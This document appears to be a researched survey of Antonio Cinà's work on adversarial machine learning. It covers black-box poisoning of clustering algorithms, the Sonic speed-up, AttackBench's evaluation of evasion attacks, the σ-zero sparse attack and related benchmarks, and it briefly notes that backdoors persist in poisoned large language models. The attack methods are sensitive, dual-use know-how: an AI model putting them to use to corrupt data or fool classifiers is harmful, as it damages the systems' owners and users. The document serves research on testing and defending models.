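Clustering, the grouping of unlabelled data, has security uses such as finding new families of malware. In *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering* (2020), Cinà, Torcinovich and Pelillo assumed an attacker who has the data and can submit altered versions of it, but sees only the resulting groups. The paper appeared in the journal Pattern Recognition in 2022.

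Most clustering algorithms aren't differentiable, so gradients are of little use here and the authors used a genetic algorithm. It makes small changes to some of the examples, checks how far the groups have shifted, and combines and varies the more successful attempts. A penalty favours slight changes to few features, so that the changes are harder to notice. The authors limited the search to 110 queries.

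Cinà and his coauthors tested the attack on pictures of clothing, CIFAR-10 photographs and newsgroup articles, against several common clustering algorithms. The larger the changes to the data, the more the resulting groups differed from the original ones. This also happened when the attacker prepared the changes on a different sample of the same kind of data. Combining several clusterings, which usually helps against random noise, didn't prevent it.

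An earlier attack by Anshuman Chhabra and colleagues altered a single example to move others into the wrong group. On images of the digits 4 and 1, it changed 152 pixels of one image and misplaced 11 images. With the same limit on the change to any pixel, the new attack altered 75 pixels on average and misplaced 12 images. The earlier attack also produced brightness values that no real image can have.

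Cinà and his co-authors also proved that their search almost surely finds the best possible attack if it can run indefinitely, but this does not guarantee anything about the first 110 queries. In some of the tests, the conditions favored the attacker, who could alter up to 60% of the targeted group in the clothing experiment.

The main practical weakness was speed, since every query required clustering the whole dataset again. *Sonic* (Villani, Lazzaro and colleagues, including Cinà, 2024) removed most of that work. An attacker usually changes only a small part of the data, so Sonic clusters the untouched part once, saves the result and adds the altered examples to it at each attempt. It does this with FISHDBC, a fast approximation of the popular HDBSCAN\* algorithm, and the finished poisoned data then goes to HDBSCAN\* itself.

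Sonic's poisoned data did about as much damage as the slower method's. With 1% of the data altered, Sonic was on average 27 times faster on MNIST and 84 times faster on CIFAR-10. With 10% altered, it was 8 to 10 times faster on MNIST and 22 times faster on CIFAR-10. On very small datasets it had no advantage.

To gain this speed, Sonic makes a stronger assumption, that the attacker knows which algorithm the victim uses. This matters little to developers testing their own systems, the use the authors emphasise, but it makes Sonic a less realistic model of an outside attacker than the 2020 attack.

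Villani and colleagues also tested whether data poisoned to attack one clustering algorithm harms others. They measured how similar each algorithm's groups were before and after the attack, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. When the attacker could make only small changes to 1% of the MNIST data, HDBSCAN\* scored 0.15, while three hierarchical methods scored 0.99 or above. With larger changes to 10% of the data, HDBSCAN\* scored 0 and the three methods scored 0.69.

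The authors report that the poison also transfers well to two other algorithms, DBSCAN and single linkage. This claim is harder to accept because, on MNIST, DBSCAN scored 0.07 and single linkage 0.04 under both the weak and the strong attack, so something other than the poison may account for much of the drop.

### From small experiments to real systems

Researchers running a controlled experiment know exactly what they corrupted and can change one condition at a time, so they can show that a failure is possible and what causes it. Because they are also the attackers, their experiments can't show how often the failure happens. The few incidents that Grosse and colleagues collected from practitioners are better evidence of that, though still weak.

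It's also uncertain how far the results extend to much larger models. VGG16, the largest network in these experiments, has about 138 million parameters, roughly a hundredth as many as the largest language model that Souly and colleagues poisoned. Their work confirms that backdoors still work at that larger scale. There is no comparable test for sponge poisoning, or for the finding that regularization can prevent a model from learning a backdoor. That effect was already much weaker in ResNet50 than in a linear classifier.

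## Benchmarks, field studies and language models since 2023

After his doctorate, Cinà worked more on evasion attacks, which alter a model's inputs. Much of this work concerns the quality of testing. His reviews had called for stronger tests of defences against poisoning, and research on evasion also needed stronger tests.

### Why a weak attack flatters a model

Researchers measure how well an image classifier resists evasion by attacking it and counting the images it still classifies correctly. A successful attack reveals a weakness, but an attack may fail either because the model is robust or because the attack is weak, badly programmed or stopped too early. The measured robustness is therefore an upper limit, which a better attack can lower.

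Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, built a benchmark for the attacks themselves, which they presented at the AAAI conference in 2025. It covers gradient-based attacks on image classifiers. New attacks of this kind appear all the time, and each paper reports that its own attack beats the earlier ones. The authors give three reasons to distrust these comparisons:

- Researchers test on different models and measure success differently. Some attacks look for any mistake within a fixed limit on the change to the image, and researchers report how often they succeed. Others look for the smallest change that causes a mistake, and researchers report the median size. The two figures aren't comparable.
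- Programmers rewrite attacks for public software libraries without checking that the new version works as well as the original.
- Some attacks get more computation than others. Giving each attack the same number of steps doesn't solve this, because one attack may consult the model twice per step and another many more times.

An earlier platform, DeepSec, had compared 16 attacks, but only at one arbitrary limit on how much they could change the input. Nicholas Carlini had also criticised flaws in its code.

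### Equal budgets and the optimality score

AttackBench allows each attack 2,000 queries per image. A query is either a forward pass, in which the model classifies the image, or a backward pass, which computes the gradient. An attack that makes one of each per step therefore gets 1,000 steps. The software counts queries through a wrapper around the model, so the attack's code needs no changes. When the queries run out, the wrapper returns the correct label and a zero gradient, so the attack can keep running without crashing but makes no further progress.

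The wrapper also saves the best adversarial example found during the attack. Many attack programs return only the last one, even if an earlier one needed a smaller change.

To compare attacks that work within a fixed limit with the others, AttackBench searches for the smallest limit at which each one succeeds. It tries up to ten limits, first doubling or halving the limit and then narrowing the range. All these runs share a total of 2,000 queries.

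A curve then plots the model's accuracy against the size of the change the attacker may make. It starts at the model's normal accuracy and falls as the permitted change grows. A stronger attack makes it fall sooner and leaves a smaller area underneath.

To judge how good an attack is, they compare it with an imaginary best attack. For each image, they take the smallest successful change that any of the tested attacks found. The optimality score is:

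score = (ρ × ε₀ − A) / (ρ × ε₀ − B)

Here ρ is the model's normal accuracy, and ε₀ is the size of change at which the best attack has fooled the model on every image. A is the area under the tested attack's curve up to ε₀, and B is the area under the best attack's curve. The product ρ × ε₀ is the area under the curve of an attack that never fools the model.

For example, if the normal accuracy is 0.9 and ε₀ is 10, a useless attack leaves an area of 9. If the best attack leaves 3 and the tested attack leaves 4, the score is (9 − 4)/(9 − 3), or about 83%. Scores range from 0% for a useless attack to 100% for one that matches the best attack on every image. The final ranking uses the average over several models, so an attack can't rank first by doing well on just one of them.

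Each attack is scored only against the best results from the attacks tested, so if they all miss the same weakness, all their scores are too high. An attack will also score close to 100% almost automatically when few of the others are good, because most of the results it is compared with are its own.

### What the comparison found

Cinà and his co-authors tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six public libraries and the inventors' own code, on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models, some with defences and some without. They report a total of 815 experiments, but the runs they list add up to 650, with all 102 implementations tested on each CIFAR-10 model and 35 of them on each ImageNet model.

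They ranked the attacks separately for four ways of measuring the change to an image. These are the two best scores for each on CIFAR-10:

| Measure of change | Best attack | Second |
|---|---|---|
| Number of values changed (ℓ0) | σ-zero, 98.4% | FMN, 85.3% |
| Sum of all changes (ℓ1) | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD-ℓ1, 90.9% |
| Straight-line distance (ℓ2) | DDN, 92.9% | APGD, 92.9% |
| Largest single change (ℓ∞) | APGDt, 97.6% | APGD, 97.5% |

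σ-zero, DDN and APGDt also came first on ImageNet. Almost all the leading attacks rescale the gradient, so that its size doesn't dictate how far the attack moves at each step, and the winners all vary the length of their steps during the search. No attack scored 100%, so someone testing a model would do better to combine several.

An attack's speed did not reliably indicate its quality. The VFGA attack needed only about 400 queries per image on CIFAR-10, but its success rate fell from 94% there to 64% on ImageNet.

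More worryingly, an attack's score can depend heavily on who wrote the code. On CIFAR-10, with changes measured by their sum, the original version of APGD scored 90.9%, while the version in ART, a public library, scored about 26%. The ART version starts its search from five random points instead of one, and the extra starts used up the queries before the attack had tried smaller changes.

Extra starts usually help an attack that has unlimited time, so ART's default setting isn't quite a programming error. The low score comes from combining that setting with AttackBench's budget. But a developer who ran the ART version with a similar budget would still get a misleading result.

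The original code isn't always the safer choice either. On ImageNet, the original APGD scored 36.2% when changes to the image were measured by straight-line distance and 39.1% when they were measured by the largest single change. The version in another library, AdvLib, scored 95.9% and 97%. By default, the two versions use different formulas to judge how close the model is to making a mistake.

The authors also report five programming errors, of which they describe three:

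- The original code for an attack called BB crashes if its starting images don't all fool the model.
- The TorchAttacks version of DeepFool can fail when it processes images in batches, because it looks for a class that doesn't exist.
- The Foolbox version of FMN crashes when it tries to limit the number of changed values.

A tester would notice a crash. A poor default setting is probably more dangerous, because the program finishes normally and the model looks robust.

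### Can a certificate rest on these tests?

Cinà, Pintor and colleagues extended the argument from research to regulation in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), which they presented that June at Ital-IA, an Italian conference on artificial intelligence. The EU AI Act sets robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems, and they ask how far the tests used to show compliance can be trusted. A model tested with a weak attack could pass and still be easy to fool. They recommend checking an attack's code before relying on it, particularly in safety-critical or regulated settings.

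The paper reports no new experiments. It relies on AttackBench, and its main example is the fall from 90.9% to 26%. This is good evidence that an apparently standard test can be much too weak, but it doesn't show that any regulator or company has approved a system based on such a test. The argument also doesn't apply to defences with a mathematical proof that no change below a certain size can alter the answer, since such a proof doesn't depend on an attack.

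### Changing as few values as possible

Cinà's own attack ranked first when attacks were compared by the number of values they changed. In *σ-zero*, Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2025) look for the smallest set of values in an image that an attacker must change to make the model misclassify it. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, three for each pixel. Finding the smallest set exactly is computationally intractable in general.

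The attack instead approximates the number of changed values with the smooth count from sponge poisoning. The search mainly pushes the model towards a mistake while the model is still right and aims for fewer changes once it is wrong, alternating between the two.

The smooth count alone leaves small changes all over the image, so σ-zero erases every change below a threshold after each step. It raises the threshold when the image already fools the model and lowers it otherwise.

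The authors compared σ-zero with two other kinds of attack. FMN is fast but changes more values. BB can find small sets of changes but is slow, and here it starts from an image that the model already misclassifies. Each table cell gives the median number of values changed and the average time per image.

| Target model | σ-zero | BB | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks | 11, 0.7 s | 16, 4.7 s | 26, 0.6 s |
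| CIFAR-10, trained to resist ℓ1 attacks | 32, 0.4 s | 34, 5.3 s | 52, 0.2 s |
| ImageNet, no defence | 5, 1.2 s | 7, 232 s | 12, 0.7 s |
| ImageNet, trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks | 23, 5.7 s | 31, 178 s | 58, 4.3 s |

σ-zero needed the fewest changes on all four models. Its lead over BB is sometimes only a couple of values, but it is far faster, especially on ImageNet. It also almost always found some adversarial example when the authors set no limit on the number of changes, which matters for a test, since a search that gives up makes the model look robust.

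The 98.4% AttackBench result is a little less impressive than it looks, because only five other implementations competed in that category, compared with 42 implementations for straight-line distance. BB, the closest rival in the σ-zero paper, wasn't among the five. Cinà also led both the AttackBench and σ-zero papers. However, the σ-zero paper does include BB, and the code for both projects is public, so other researchers can check the results.

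σ-zero is less convincing as a simulation of a real attacker. It requires full access to the model, and it limits only how many values change, not how much each one changes, so a person may be able to see the altered pixels. It is mainly useful for revealing weaknesses that other tests miss, since a model trained to resist small changes across the whole image may still fail when a few values change a lot.

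The idea goes back to Villani's master's thesis at Ca' Foscari, *Towards Minimally Perturbed Adversarial Images with l0 Approximation*, dated March 2023. Villani used an approximation of the l0 norm to attack ResNet18 and VGG16 on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, and he reported a good compromise between speed and effectiveness. The sponge experiments also used both networks and both datasets.

### Outside attackers and medical explanations

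An outsider usually can't compute the gradients of a company's model, but can prepare adversarial examples on other models, known as surrogates, and hope that they also fool the target. In *TransferBench*, Brau, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared 15 attacks that combine several surrogates, many of which also query the target. The existing methods did worse than simple baselines in harder and more varied conditions than earlier researchers had used, and *TransferBench* reports that querying the target brought "little to no benefit". Cinà is third of the eight authors.

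Cinà is the corresponding author of *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition* (2026), which covers a different kind of failure, in which the model's answer stays the same but the explanation changes. Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues tested ten methods that highlight the parts of an image behind a model's diagnosis, using eight networks and images of skin, retinas and chests. They changed each pixel value by less than 1% of its range, kept the diagnosis the same and compared the highlighted areas before and after.

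On a scale where 1 means identical, Saliency, a simple method, scored between 0.27 and 0.45 on convolutional networks, a common type for images. SmoothGrad, which is designed to cope with noise, scored between 0.62 and 0.93. Ordinary image damage such as compression also altered the explanations, and no method was best by every measure. The authors warn that a doctor might use such a map to choose where to take a biopsy, but they measured only changes in the maps and did not test whether these affected doctors' decisions.

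### Counting fake brand accounts

In a benchmark, researchers choose the models, images and budget, so they can rank methods fairly but can't tell how often anyone uses them. A field study counts what people actually do under conditions the researchers don't control. Cinà contributed to a field study of online fraud, though the fraudsters were deceiving customers on social media, not attacking machine learning models.

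In *The Imitation Game*, Acharya, Lazzaro and colleagues (2024) studied how people create accounts that impersonate well-known brands and use them to approach victims on X, Instagram, Telegram and YouTube. Many companies now answer customers' questions on social media, so a fraudster with a convincing profile can answer first.

For *The Imitation Game*, the researchers collected 1.3 million user profiles and 33 million posts between May and October 2023. They found 349,411 "squatted" accounts, whose usernames exploit a brand's name, making up about 27% of the collected profiles. These figures don't measure the share of fake accounts across the platforms, the number of victims or the money lost.

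Acharya and colleagues shared their findings with the 100 top brands and worked with one of them to check that the abuse mattered in practice. They concluded that the platforms were failing to protect brands and users from this kind of squatting. They also proposed customer education, clearer signs that an account is genuine, and a detection model that platforms could use to find abusive accounts early.

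Cinà is sixth of the eight authors. Bhupendra Acharya of CISPA is first, Dario Lazzaro of Genoa is second, and Lea Schönherr and Thorsten Holz of CISPA are last. Two of the others worked at PayPal. Data collection began while Cinà was in Schönherr's group and continued after he moved to Genoa, so the paper probably grew out of his months in Saarbrücken. His place in the list suggests a supporting role, and the study is better evidence of his collaborations than of his own research programme on fraud.

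### Language models as security tools

According to a University of Verona biography, Cinà has more recently become interested in using large language models to improve cybersecurity. His work usually studies models as the targets of attacks instead.

The University of Genoa lists *Exploring the Potential of LLMs for Code Deobfuscation* (2025) among Cinà's publications. Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it does the same job but is hard to read. Companies use it to protect their software, and criminals use it to hide what malware does. Recovering a readable version, called deobfuscation, is slow work for a human analyst. A language model could save a lot of that time, provided the simpler program still does exactly what the obfuscated one did.
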